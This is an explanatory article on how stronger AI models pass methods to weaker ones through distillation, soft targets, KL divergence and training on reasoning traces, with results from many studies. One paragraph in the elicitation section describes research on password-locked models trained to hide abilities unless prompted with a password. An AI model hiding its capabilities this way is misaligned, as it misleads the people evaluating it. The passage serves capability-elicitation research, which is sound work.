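# How stronger AI models pass procedural knowledge to weaker ones

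## What procedural knowledge is and how one model can pass it to another

Procedural knowledge is knowledge of how to do a class of tasks, such as multiplying any two three-digit numbers, as opposed to knowledge of a fact, such as that 127 times 348 is 44,196. AI models acquire both kinds, and a strong model can pass its methods to a weaker one. It can write examples for the weaker model to train on, grade the weaker model's attempts, write a program for it to run, or write instructions for it to read. People usually do this because strong models are expensive to run, and a cheaper model with the right method can sometimes do the same job. Researchers call the model that supplies the method the teacher and the model meant to acquire it the student.

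### Weights, context and harness

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given any text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. Repeating these steps produces whole essays, proofs and computer programs.

The model's weights and its context determine the probabilities. The weights are the billions of numbers set during training, and they stay the same from one use to the next. The context is all the text available to the model at that moment, including the question, any instructions or documents, and whatever the model has written so far. A developer can change the model's behavior by changing either one.

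Developers train a model's weights in stages. In pre-training, they adjust the weights so that the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning follows, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes two main techniques. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies examples and adjusts the weights to make them more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, and training makes the rewarded ones more probable and the penalized ones less so. Many current models have learned through reinforcement learning to write out step-by-step reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Distillation means training a student's weights on a teacher's output.

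A model by itself only produces text. The harness is the software around it that supplies tools, files and instructions, and carries out the actions specified in the model's output. An agent is a model that pursues a goal through a harness.

### Methods, facts and memorized answers

Philosophers have long argued over whether knowing how to do something is just a matter of knowing facts. Gilbert Ryle held in the 1940s that it is not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* gives the example of a swimming instructor who points at a swimmer and truthfully tells you that this is a way you could swim too. You now know a true proposition about how to swim, but you may still be unable to do it. Philosophers on the other side reply that someone who can swim does know a fact, but represents it in a practical way. Some compare this representation to a computer program, which breaks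 a task into operations that the system can already execute. The dispute can stay open here, since both sides accept that the person by the pool cannot yet swim in the sense that matters. The comparison with a program also applies to AI models, because a written method is useful only to a reader who can perform each of its steps.

There is evidence that language models also treat methods and facts differently. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) estimated how strongly each of 5 million pre-training documents had influenced two models' answers to particular questions. The models had 7 billion and 35 billion weights. A document that helped a model calculate the slope of one line tended to help it with other lines too, whereas each factual question mostly drew on its own set of documents. For the smaller model, the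 answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions and 7.4% of the reasoning questions. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. The influential documents for slope questions often contained the formula, or code that applied it. This is good evidence that the difference exists, but the study searched only a sample of the training data and its reasoning tasks were simple school mathematics, so it gives only weak evidence about how far the difference extends.

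A correct answer alone does not show whether a model followed a procedure or recalled the solution. Questions from published tests often appear in pre-training data, sometimes reworded, so success on new instances of a task is better evidence of procedural knowledge.

### One method in five forms

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2023) used a small puzzle in their experiments for *Large Language Models as Tool Makers*. Five books stand on a shelf: white, green, brown, gray and orange. The gray book is to the right of the orange one. The green book is second from the right. The brown book is to the right of the white one and to the left of the orange one. Of the 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible orders, only white, brown, orange, green, gray, from left to right, fits.

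Suppose that a teacher can solve such puzzles reliably and a student cannot. The teacher could hand over the bare answer. That settles this shelf and is no help with the next one. (A few thousand puzzles with their answers are another matter, because a student that trains on them may work out the rule for itself.)

A reasoning trace contains the steps that lead to an answer as well as the answer itself. In a puzzle about the order of five colored items, for example, the trace might start with green, which is second from the right and so takes fourth place. Brown comes after white and before orange, and gray comes after orange, so the remaining places go to white, brown, orange and gray, in that order. A student model that trains on many such traces can learn to produce the same kind of working on puzzles it has never seen.

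Alternatively, the student can write a solution first and the teacher can correct it. If the student puts green fourth, white first and orange second, the teacher can accept the first two placements and mark the third as wrong, since brown has to stand between white and orange. The student then trains on these marks, which gives it feedback on its own errors. A polished solution by someone else may never address those errors.

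Cai and colleagues had GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, write a function that takes a list of objects and a list of conditions, tries every possible order and returns the first one that meets all the conditions. The cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo only had to translate each clue into a condition, for example that gray's position number must be larger than orange's. The computer did the searching, which takes almost no time for 120 orders.

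Finally, the teacher could write instructions: place any object whose position a clue gives directly, combine the left-and-right clues into a chain, fill the gaps, and check the result against every clue. The student reads these instructions before each puzzle and follows them as well as it can.

Training on traces or corrections stores the method in the student's weights. It then takes up no room in the context, but nobody can read it there or copy it into a different model. The search function is stored as code, and the instructions are stored as text that the model reads. People can inspect and edit both and give them to another model, but both are lost if someone deletes the file. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes a general trend towards putting know-how in the context and the harness rather than changing the weights.

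A student model that is given a procedure usually still relies on its own weights for part of the task. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 79.7% of the ordering puzzles correctly when it used GPT-4's function. The function's exhaustive search finds the right order if the conditions are right, so most of the remaining errors presumably came from turning the English clues into code, which the student still had to do itself.

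### A test for transfer

A method has passed from one model to another when the weaker model does better on new instances of a task because of something the stronger model made. Copying, delegation and elicitation can also raise the weaker model's score and be mistaken for transfer.

Copying fails on new instances. In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) trained a small mathematics model on its own correct answers. Its score rose by 10.7 points on the training questions and by 0.8 on new ones. Written material can fail in the same way. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests how much agents are helped by skill files, which are packages of written instructions, sometimes with scripts. It accepts only files that give expertise for a whole class of problems, and rejects any that contain expected outputs or numbers specific to one task, because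 such a file would be an answer key.

In delegation, the stronger model does the work. A harness that forwards every hard puzzle to the teacher will get excellent scores, but once the teacher is switched off, the student will do no better than before. The search function can fairly be counted as transfer, so long as "the student" means the model together with its files. Although the student does not do the searching, GPT-4 wrote the function once, from three sample puzzles, and took no part in solving the later ones.

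The word "because" in the test requires a comparison, which Kim and colleagues provide. The same small model scored 62.6% on new questions before further training. Training on its own correct answers raised its score to only 63.4%, while training on answers from a stronger teacher, a copy of the model that had been through reinforcement learning, raised it to 74.2%. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from the teacher's answers rather than the extra practice.

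### Elicitation

Elicitation is harder to rule out, because a student that passes the test may have learned no new method. The teacher's material may only have drawn out an ability the student already had. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt and Roger, 2024) created such cases deliberately by training models to hide certain abilities unless the prompt contained a password. A few good demonstrations were often enough to restore the hidden ability in full without the password. It would be odd to say that those demonstrations taught the skill, but the models' earlier scores could not have shown that it was already there. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a latent ability and an absent one can start from the same score.

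Where, then, should the line go? Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, draw it around what a model can practically produce within a limited budget of tries and search. Making a rare behavior common counts as elicitation. Bringing a behavior within reach for the first time counts as creation. The usual measurement is pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k tries. If the model solves a problem with probability p on each try, then

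pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds on 1% of tries has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 tries. If one success in 256 tries counts as having the ability, the model probably already had it, even though it would fail a single try 99% of the time.

Success over many tries is evidence of ability only when a lucky guess is unlikely. A model that put the five books in random order would be right about once in 120 tries, so it would have about an 88% chance of finding the correct order at least once in 256 tries. Pass@k also usually checks only the final answer, not how the model reached it. The teacher in the experiment by Kim and colleagues was far more accurate than the original model on a single try, but over 256 tries it solved no larger a share of the questions. By that measure, its student became more reliable but could not solve more questions. Kim and colleagues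 nevertheless argue that the teacher's solutions were of a quality that the original model did not produce. Both can be true if a model sometimes gets the right answer through poor reasoning.

Other students do seem to become able to solve problems they couldn't solve before. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compares a 7-billion-weight mathematics model with a version trained on reasoning traces from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. The trained version stayed well ahead however many tries both models had. We would expect this if the traces taught the model something new, but researchers disagree about whether that was a way of reasoning or mathematical knowledge. The paper attributes the gain to new reasoning patterns, while Kim and colleagues attribute it to knowledge, because the gain over many tries did not appear when they trained a student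 only on questions it could already sometimes answer.

Donoway and colleagues propose measuring the learning itself. For each training example, record the model's prediction error just before it trains on that example, subtract the finished model's average error on new examples, and add up the differences:

excess description length = Σ (error before training on example i − final error on new examples)

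The total estimates, in bits, how much usable information training added to the weights. Training may need to add very little to bring out a latent ability, but it has to build a missing one from the data. This measure applies only to training, so it cannot show whether a program or an instruction file brought out a latent ability or supplied a missing one.

### How much of the gap the student closes

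Studies of transfer use different tasks and different models, and a gain of ten points can be large or small. A common scale helps. Gap recovered is the share of the teacher's lead over the untaught student that the student gains from the transfer:

gap recovered = (after − before) / (teacher − before)

If a student rises from 30% to 50% and its teacher scores 70%, the student has recovered (50 − 30) / (70 − 30) = 0.5 of the gap between them. On the ordering puzzles, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 66.4% when it reasoned in words and 79.7% with the function. GPT-4 scored 88.8% when it reasoned in words, so GPT-3.5 Turbo recovered 0.59 of the gap. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, the student rose from 62.6% to 74.2% and the teacher scored 74.8%, so the student recovered 0.95 of the gap.

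The ratio cannot measure the transfer when the teacher has no lead over the student. On a set of remainder problems that Cai and colleagues also tried, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo both scored zero without a program, so the denominator is zero, even though GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 100% with the program GPT-4 wrote. Some papers also report a similar-looking ratio that measures something else. The "normalized gain" in *SkillsBench* divides the student's improvement by the distance from its starting score to a perfect score, without using the teacher's score. For the student that rises from 30% to 50%, it would be 0.29.

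Neither ratio can be calculated without the "before" score, and many announcements of distilled models or new instruction files give only the score afterwards. A student that ends at 50% may have started at 30%, 49%, or 55%. Li and colleagues ran each of their agents with and without skill files. The files in their main comparison did not come from a teacher model, but the results show the same problem. With the files, DeepSeek V4 Pro completed 50.1% of the tasks and Gemini 3.5 Flash completed 48.2%. Without them, the scores were 26.9% and 41.1%, so the files raised DeepSeek's score by 23 points and Gemini's by 7.

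## Training on the stronger model's output probabilities

A teacher model's text shows which tokens the model picked, but not how probable the alternatives were. Soft-target distillation trains the student on the teacher's full set of probabilities. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave the method its standard form, working with images and speech rather than text.

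### Soft targets and temperature

A network that classifies photographs may assign a picture of a BMW a very small probability of being a garbage truck and a far smaller probability of being a carrot. Both answers are wrong, but Hinton and colleagues point out that the ratio of their probabilities reflects what the network has learned about which things look alike, information that the human label "BMW" doesn't contain.

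The network first computes a score z for each category. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities, and a number T, the temperature, sets how evenly it spreads them:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose the scores are 4 for BMW, 2 for garbage truck and 0 for carrot. At temperature 1 the probabilities are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. At temperature 2 they are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The order stays the same, but the wrong answers now account for a third of the probability, so they count for more in training.

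The student trains on a weighted sum of two losses. With p for the teacher's probabilities and q for the student's,

loss = a × T² × (−Σ pᵢ log qᵢ) + b × (−log q of the correct answer)

Both models use the raised temperature in the first term, and the student uses temperature 1 in the second. Hinton and colleagues usually got the best results with b much smaller than a. The factor T² compensates for the raised temperature, which shrinks the first term's effect on the student's weights by about that much.

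The first term can distinguish between students that have the same loss on the label. For example, two students that both give BMW a probability of 0.87 have a label loss of 0.14. One also matches the teacher on the wrong answers, while the other reverses their probabilities, giving 0.12 to the carrot. Their losses against the soft targets at temperature 1 are 0.44 and 0.64. At temperature 2, after multiplying by T², the difference grows from 0.20 to 0.62.

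A higher temperature does not always give better results. It puts more weight on the teacher's very small probabilities, which may be mostly noise, and a small student may lack the capacity to learn them. In Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, language-model students did best at temperature 2, while at temperature 5 one small student's mathematics score dropped sharply to 8.3%.

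Hinton and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller one made 146 after ordinary training and 74 when trained with the large network's soft targets, recovering 91% of the gap. The comparison slightly favors distillation, because the ordinary small network had no protection against overfitting. In a fairer experiment on speech, the teacher was the average of ten networks, and the student had the same design as each of them. The student reached 58.9% accuracy with ordinary training and 60.8% with distillation, compared with 61.1% for the teacher.

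The researchers also removed every 3 from the student's training images, and the student still recognized 877 of the 1,010 3s in the test set. Most of its remaining errors came from a bias against answering "3". This bias was a single number, and when the researchers corrected it, the student recognized 98.6% of the 3s. They chose the correction using the test set, so the 98.6% is somewhat inflated. But a single number can't encode the shape of a 3, so the student must have learned the shape from the probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" on images of other digits.

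Facts can leak in the same way. *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025) describes teachers that had memorized a fixed set of inputs and labels. Students trained on soft targets for part of the set also learned something about the labels of the rest. A student's success on new items is therefore weaker evidence that it learned a method from the teacher if the teacher had memorized those items.

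### From single predictions to whole texts

A language model makes such a prediction at every position in a text, so a developer can compare teacher and student at each position and add up the losses. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, called this word-level distillation and tried it on machine translation. They also wanted the student to learn from the teacher's complete translations.

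A soft target for whole sentences would need a probability for every possible sentence, and there are far too many. Kim and Rush instead used a single sentence, an approximation to the teacher's most probable translation. They trained a teacher, had it translate every sentence in the training set, and trained the student on those translations as if people had written them. The teacher translated using beam search, which extends several promising partial sentences in parallel. *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Non-autoregressive Machine Translation* (2019) describes the result as soft-target distillation over sentences with the temperature approaching zero, where the most probable sentence gets all the probability.

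Sequence-level distillation worked much better than word-level distillation from English to German, even though it seems to discard what made soft targets useful. Kim and Rush scored translations by BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation. The teacher scored 19.5, and the student trained without the teacher scored 17.6. Word-level distillation raised the student's score to 17.7, closing about 5% of the gap, while sequence-level distillation raised it to 19.0, closing about 74%. From Thai to English, with far less training data, the two methods did about equally well. Combining them sometimes helped further, which suggests that they pass on slightly different information.

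Sequence-level training also made the student concentrate more probability on its top translation, which received 16.9% of the total on average, compared with 0.9% in the ordinary German student. The sequence-trained student translated better but was worse at predicting what human translators had written. Its perplexity, roughly the number of words a model is choosing among at each step, was 22.7, compared with 8.2 for the ordinary student. Kim and Rush's explanation is that a small model does better to learn the region around the teacher's top translation than to use its weights to model every acceptable one.

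### Forward and reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence

How far a student concentrates also depends on how training measures its distance from the teacher. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and it has two directions:

forward KL = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)]

reverse KL = Σ q(x) log [q(x) / p(x)]

As before, p is the teacher's distribution and q is the student's. Both divergences are zero when the two models agree exactly. The soft-target loss of Hinton and colleagues equals forward KL plus a term that doesn't depend on the student, so minimizing the loss also minimizes forward KL.

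Suppose a teacher, given a quadratic equation, starts by factoring 49.5% of the time, by using the quadratic formula 49.5% of the time, and by differentiating, which doesn't help, 1% of the time. Suppose also that the student is too limited to copy these probabilities. It can either spread its probability evenly over the three methods or put 98% on factoring and 1% on each of the others.

| Student | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
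|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Concentrated on factoring | 1.59 | 0.63 |

Forward KL is lower for the spread-out student, and reverse KL is lower for the concentrated one. Forward KL weights its terms by the teacher's probabilities, so it heavily penalizes a student that neglects the formula, which the teacher uses half the time. The spread-out student avoids that penalty, even though it differentiates a third of the time. Reverse KL weights its terms by the student's own probabilities, so neglecting the formula adds almost nothing to it, while frequent differentiation adds a lot.

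Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, proved an exact version of the first half. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. For a student with a softmax output that has finished training on forward KL,

student's entropy = teacher's entropy + remaining forward KL,

with each quantity averaged over the training contexts. The student ends up more spread out than its teacher by exactly the amount it has failed to match. Reverse KL comes with no such guarantee. It usually narrows the student, but in their small simulations it widened the student when the teacher was very hard to imitate. They also distilled larger Qwen3 models into one with 0.6 billion weights, on mathematics problems. Forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it, whichever model had written the training text. If the student starts close to the teacher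 and is able to match it, the direction makes almost no difference.

Kim and Rush's student became more concentrated, even though training on fixed text is a form of forward KL, because its target was a single translation. A student that spreads out a little from a single translation is still narrow. Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Knowledge Distillation Works in Generative Models*, found the same effect in a simulation with eight clusters of points. When a student that could model only one cluster was trained on all the data, it placed that cluster in the empty middle. When a selective teacher supplied the data, the student covered a few clusters well and missed the rest.

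Results are mixed on whether forward or reverse KL gives the better student, though *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) notes that recent work on language models increasingly favors reverse KL. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) reports a text-prediction error of 2.42 with forward KL and 2.70 with reverse KL for a student of 546 million weights. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) cites matched comparisons in mathematics where reverse KL was 2.45 points more accurate, and another study in which softening both models' probabilities reversed the ranking. Part of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of test. Text-prediction error is high for a model that leaves out things people write, while a mathematics test that scores single answers requires only one reliable way of solving the problem.

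### Fidelity and task performance

Fidelity is how closely a student model reproduces its teacher's predictions, and task performance is how often the student is right. High fidelity doesn't guarantee good task performance, and a student can perform well without it.

In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues distilled an image classifier into a network of identical design. With a small training set, the student was more accurate than its teacher. As they added synthetic images, the student agreed with the teacher more often and its accuracy fell. This makes sense because a student that copied its teacher perfectly would be only as accurate as the teacher. When the teacher was a more accurate group of three networks, the student's agreement and accuracy rose together.

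Close copying was also surprisingly hard. In a simpler experiment, where the student and teacher again had the same network design, the student matched the teacher's top answer on 79% of the images it was trained on after 300 passes through the data, and on 83% after 5,000. A perfect copy was possible, since the student could have ended up with the teacher's exact weights, but the student became one only when the researchers started it with weights already partway to the teacher's.

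Ramesh and colleagues looked for the same split in language models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. Distillation raised the smaller students' scores, but on school word problems, the similarity between a student's written solutions and its teacher's barely correlated with the student's accuracy (0.01). They conclude that distillation may pass on the ability to do a task without the teacher's way of doing it. They may be right, but their measure compares the wording of solutions, so a student could follow the teacher's steps in different words and still get a low similarity score.

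Hara and Hino (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, analyze the second case, where the student copies a flawed teacher. Their model has three small networks, which stand for the truth, the teacher and the student. The truth depends on a hidden factor that the teacher lacks, and a single number sets how strong the factor is. The student trains only on the teacher's outputs. Hara and Hino then compare two errors:

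imitation error = ½ × average of (teacher − student)²

true error = ½ × average of (truth − student)²

They prove that strengthening the hidden factor raises the true error without changing the imitation error at any point in training. The true error rises more steeply when the truth is more complex. In their most extreme case, it exceeded the imitation error by about 0.27, which is large given that the imitation error ranged from roughly 0.09 to 0.34. Using a bigger student hardly narrowed this gap. If the student copies the teacher perfectly, its true error equals the teacher's.

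Much of this follows from the setup, because nothing in the student's training depends on the missing factor. The model is also far from a real language model. It has random inputs, one missing factor, and a teacher that otherwise has the same structure as the truth, and the numerical results rest on simplified equations. The teacher's flaw is systematic, whereas Hara and Hino mention earlier work in which a student surpassed a teacher whose errors were random. The student is also never trained on correct answers. The second term of the loss in the 2015 recipe supplies them, which could teach the student some of what the teacher lacks. The warning still applies despite these limits. A falling distillation loss shows that the student is approaching the teacher, but only a separate test with known answers can show whether it is getting better at the task.

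### What the probabilities can convey

Training on soft targets requires access to the teacher's probabilities, which many commercial models don't expose. A developer may need only the probabilities of a few tokens at each position. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) studied students that trained on their own attempts. In successful runs, the tokens that were among the most likely for both teacher and student held 97–99% of the probability, and training on those shared tokens alone worked as well as training on a longer list.

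The two models also usually need the same tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, because the KL formulas compare probabilities token by token. If the teacher's tokenizer treats "196" as one token and the student's splits it into three digits, the teacher's probability for "196" has no counterpart in the student. Sequence-level distillation avoids both requirements because the student needs only the teacher's finished text, which its own tokenizer can split.

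In principle, next-token probabilities can convey a whole procedure. Their product is the probability of a complete text, so a student that matched the teacher's probabilities after every possible beginning would write each solution as often as the teacher does. Real training covers only some beginnings, so a student that makes a mistake its teacher never made may have to continue from a partial solution unlike any it trained on.

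Even on familiar problems, the probabilities show the result of a computation but not the steps the teacher's network took to reach it. Suppose a teacher answers 127 × 348 immediately, giving nearly all the probability for the first digit to 4. The probabilities contain the result and perhaps some near misses, but the student has to find its own way to multiply, and a smaller network may not be able to do that in one step. If the teacher first writes that 127 × 300 is 38,100, that 127 × 40 is 5,080 and that 127 × 8 is 1,016, each prediction requires much less computation inside the network, and the student can learn the steps one at a time.

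## Training on the stronger model's written reasoning and actions

Training on reasoning traces has become the main way to pass reasoning from a large model to a small one. It needs only access to the teacher's text, which the teacher's developer may withhold from others. Developers can train on an agent's trajectories in the same way, and these also contain examples of when to search and when to run code.

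### Fine-tuning on correct traces

The developer collects questions with known answers and has the teacher write a trace for each one, often several times. Software then checks where each trace ends up. In mathematics it compares the final answer with the known one, and in programming it runs the teacher's code against tests. The developer throws away the traces that fail, a step known as rejection sampling, and fine-tunes the student on the rest. For a question x and a trace made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss is

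loss = −Σ log q(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where q is the probability that the student gives to each token of the trace, given the question and the trace so far. If the student gives three tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, they add 0.11, 0.69 and 0.22 to the loss, so most of the pressure falls on the token that the student found least likely. This is the sequence-level distillation of Kim and Rush, with worked solutions in place of translations.

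The method dates from 2022 and 2023. *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers* (Ho, Schmid and Yun, 2023) and *Teaching Small Language Models to Reason* (Magister, Mallinson and colleagues, 2023) describe training small models on step-by-step explanations written by a large model. Hsieh and colleagues did related work on particular tasks at about the same time.

The filter checks only the final answer, so a solution that reaches the right number through two mistakes that cancel out will pass. The filter also skews the training set towards easier questions, because the teacher fails the hard ones more often.

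### Style and ability

In 2023, models trained on a stronger model's text seemed to pick up its style much more than its ability. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, trained open models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, mostly conversations that users had posted online. About 70 paid raters, who didn't know which model had written which answer, judged roughly 70% of the imitators' answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. But on tests of general knowledge, factual recall and programming, the imitators did no better than the same models before this training, and sometimes worse, and more data did not help. When asked to explain how one reinforcement-learning algorithm improves on another, the best imitator wrote an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but its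 explanation was completely wrong.

Gudibande and colleagues argued that ChatGPT had learned far more in pre-training than the open models had, and that an imitation set perhaps a thousand times smaller than a pre-training set could not close the gap. They advised developers to build better base models instead. But when they trained a model on 6,000 ChatGPT answers to one kind of factual question, its accuracy on such questions rose sharply and approached ChatGPT's.

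The Chinese company DeepSeek tried imitation on a much larger scale. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company trained a large reasoning model, R1, and fine-tuned six smaller open models on about 800,000 samples. About 600,000 of these were reasoning traces with correct answers, written by an intermediate version of R1. DeepSeek removed traces that mixed languages or were hard to read. It did not use reinforcement learning on the smaller models.

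| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Student, Llama 70B | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Student, Qwen 32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Student, Qwen 14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Student, Llama 8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Student, Qwen 7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Student, Qwen 1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
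| GPT-4o, for comparison | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The scores are percentages. AIME is a competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a confident tone doesn't raise the score and guessing barely does. The students had therefore learned more than a style. The smallest student scored three times as high as GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, on AIME, but well below it on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, and on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science where guessing gets about 25%. That fits what Gudibande and colleagues said about knowledge. A very small model can apparently learn from traces how to work through an algebra problem, but the traces don't give it the chemistry knowledge it lacks.

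DeepSeek did not publish its students' scores before training alongside these results, so they do not show how much of the gap the students recovered. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) does report a starting score. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model, on only 17,000 of R1's traces, and its score on AIME 2024 rose from 16.7% to 56.7%. R1 scored 79.8%, so the student recovered about 0.63 of the gap. This figure is rough because AIME 2024 has only 30 questions and the two groups ran their tests differently. DeepSeek measured QwQ-32B-Preview, another reasoning model, at 50.0% on AIME 2024, while Li and colleagues measured it at 33.3%.

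Imitation worked much better in 2025 partly because the base models were stronger, as Gudibande and colleagues had called for. The training was also narrower. About three quarters of DeepSeek's samples were mathematics and code, which made it closer to the narrow imitation that had worked in Gudibande's study than to the broad imitation that had failed. The form of the text mattered too. Li and colleagues trained two copies of the same Qwen model, one on about 4,600 long traces from QwQ and the other on short solutions from a public dataset. The long traces raised the model's AIME score from 16.7% to 40.0%, while the short solutions lowered it to 13.3%. Part of the benefit came from doing more work on each problem. The student trained on long traces wrote about 16,000 tokens per AIME question, compared with about 800 before training.

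DeepSeek also tested whether a small model needs a teacher by running reinforcement learning directly on the 32-billion-weight Qwen model for more than 10,000 steps. The resulting model scored 47.0% on AIME, compared with 72.6% for the model trained on traces, and it also did worse on the other three tests. Early attempts with models of 7 and 16 billion weights had failed, with answers that grew longer and more repetitive but no more accurate. A later run on a 7-billion-weight mathematics model did work, reaching 22.3% on AIME. The comparison leaves out the compute used to train R1, but for anyone who already has a strong teacher, training on its traces looks like a much better choice. Traces can't replace reinforcement learning everywhere, since R1 itself acquired its reasoning that way.

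The students may already have had much of this ability. Li and colleagues found that the trained Qwen model did about as well on a set of olympiad problems in one try as the untrained one did in 2 to 16 tries, as measured by pass@k. If we count what a model can solve in a limited number of tries as ability it already has, much of the gain came from eliciting that ability. Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker open model, solved fewer than 10% of these problems even with eight tries, and training on the 17,000 traces barely improved it. Yet DeepSeek's student, built on the same base model and trained on 800,000 samples, reached 50.4% on AIME. The tests differ, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it looks as though a small set of traces can bring out an existing ability and a far larger set can build a new one.

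### What the student learns from a trace

A weaker model might learn from a trace's correct facts, correct arithmetic, characteristic phrases or order of steps. Li and colleagues tried to separate the effects of these features by damaging 4,618 correct mathematics traces from QwQ in various ways. They trained a fresh copy of the Qwen model on each damaged set and averaged its scores on four mathematics tests.

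To damage the content, the researchers replaced some of the digits with random ones, deleted sentences with words such as "wait", or used traces that ended in wrong answers. To damage the structure, they had another model split each trace into steps at each change of approach or self-check. They then shuffled the steps, deleted them, or inserted steps from traces about other problems. They left the final write-up after the reasoning unchanged.

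| Training traces | Average score | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|
| None (untaught student) | 56.7 | – |
| Intact | 66.3 | 100% |
| 50% of digits random | 64.2 | 78% |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1 | 67% |
| All sentences with "wait" and similar words removed | 63.0 | 66% |
| 70% of digits random | 62.0 | 55% |
| All digits random | 2.7 | none |
| 33% of steps shuffled | 62.3 | 58% |
| 67% of steps shuffled | 57.2 | 5% |
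| All steps shuffled | 56.1 | none |
| All steps deleted | 49.5 | none |
| All steps from other problems | 44.5 | none |

Li and colleagues conclude that a trace's structure matters and that the content of its individual steps has little effect. The evidence that structure matters is good. A student trained on fully shuffled traces gained nothing, although the traces still contained every correct step. More than 92% of its answers opened with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. Another student, trained on traces with two thirds of their steps deleted, used such words 45 times as often as it had before training, and its score fell. Both students illustrate the 2023 objection, since they picked up the teacher's manner without its ability.

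The second part needs qualifying. Wrong answers lowered the student's score by only 3.2 points, but the whole training had raised it by only 9.6, so a third of the benefit was lost. A trace that ends in a wrong answer may also contain many correct steps. If 70% of the digits are random, the right digit still appears in its place about 37% of the time (the 30% left alone, plus a tenth of the 70%), while each wrong digit appears only 7% of the time. A student could still learn that the right digit is the most likely one. When every digit is random, that signal disappears, and the score fell to 2.7%, far below the student's score before training. The student seems able to recover the content through a great deal of noise, probably because it already knows most of it.

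That also means the student has little left to learn from many steps in a trace. In *Validity-Calibrated Reasoning Distillation*, Saadi and Wang (2026) gave a student with 1.5 billion weights and its 7-billion-weight teacher the same partial solutions, and had a third model rate the next token each proposed. The student's proposal scored at least as high as the teacher's 28.8% of the time, though the two may have simply agreed in some of these cases, and the rater was itself a small model. Saadi and Wang then multiplied the distillation loss at each token by the ratio of the student's rating to the teacher's, so that training gives more weight to steps within the student's reach and less to those where it is far behind. Their student averaged 59.96% on a set of mathematics tests, 2.09 points above the best competing method.

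Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, a study from November 2026, looked inside the student for the habit of thinking aloud. To vary this habit in the teacher, they blended the weights of a reasoning model with those of a related model that answers briefly:

teacher's weights = (1 − λ) × reasoning model + λ × short-answer model

As λ rises from 0 to 1, the blended teacher stops thinking aloud, mostly over a narrow range of λ. The researchers blended three such pairs of models at six values of λ and trained three students, with 0.5 to 1 billion weights, on the teachers' correct solutions. They froze each student's original weights and trained only a small add-on called an adapter, which can change each layer in 16 directions. The adapters of students whose teachers thought aloud had 5 to 8 of these directions in common, and these shared directions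 were largely missing when the teacher had stopped thinking aloud.

When Kim and colleagues removed the shared directions from students of the pure reasoning models, words such as "wait" and "recheck" fell from 22.0 to 0.6 per 1,000 words, and the average answer shrank from 4,820 tokens to 1,075. Accuracy rose from 13.9% to 24.7%, because learning to think at length had harmed these very small students, which had scored 26.9% before any training. They also added the directions, at double strength, to students trained on short answers. The reflective words came back, but the students hardly ever finished an answer. For two of the three teacher pairs, they finished about one in a thousand.

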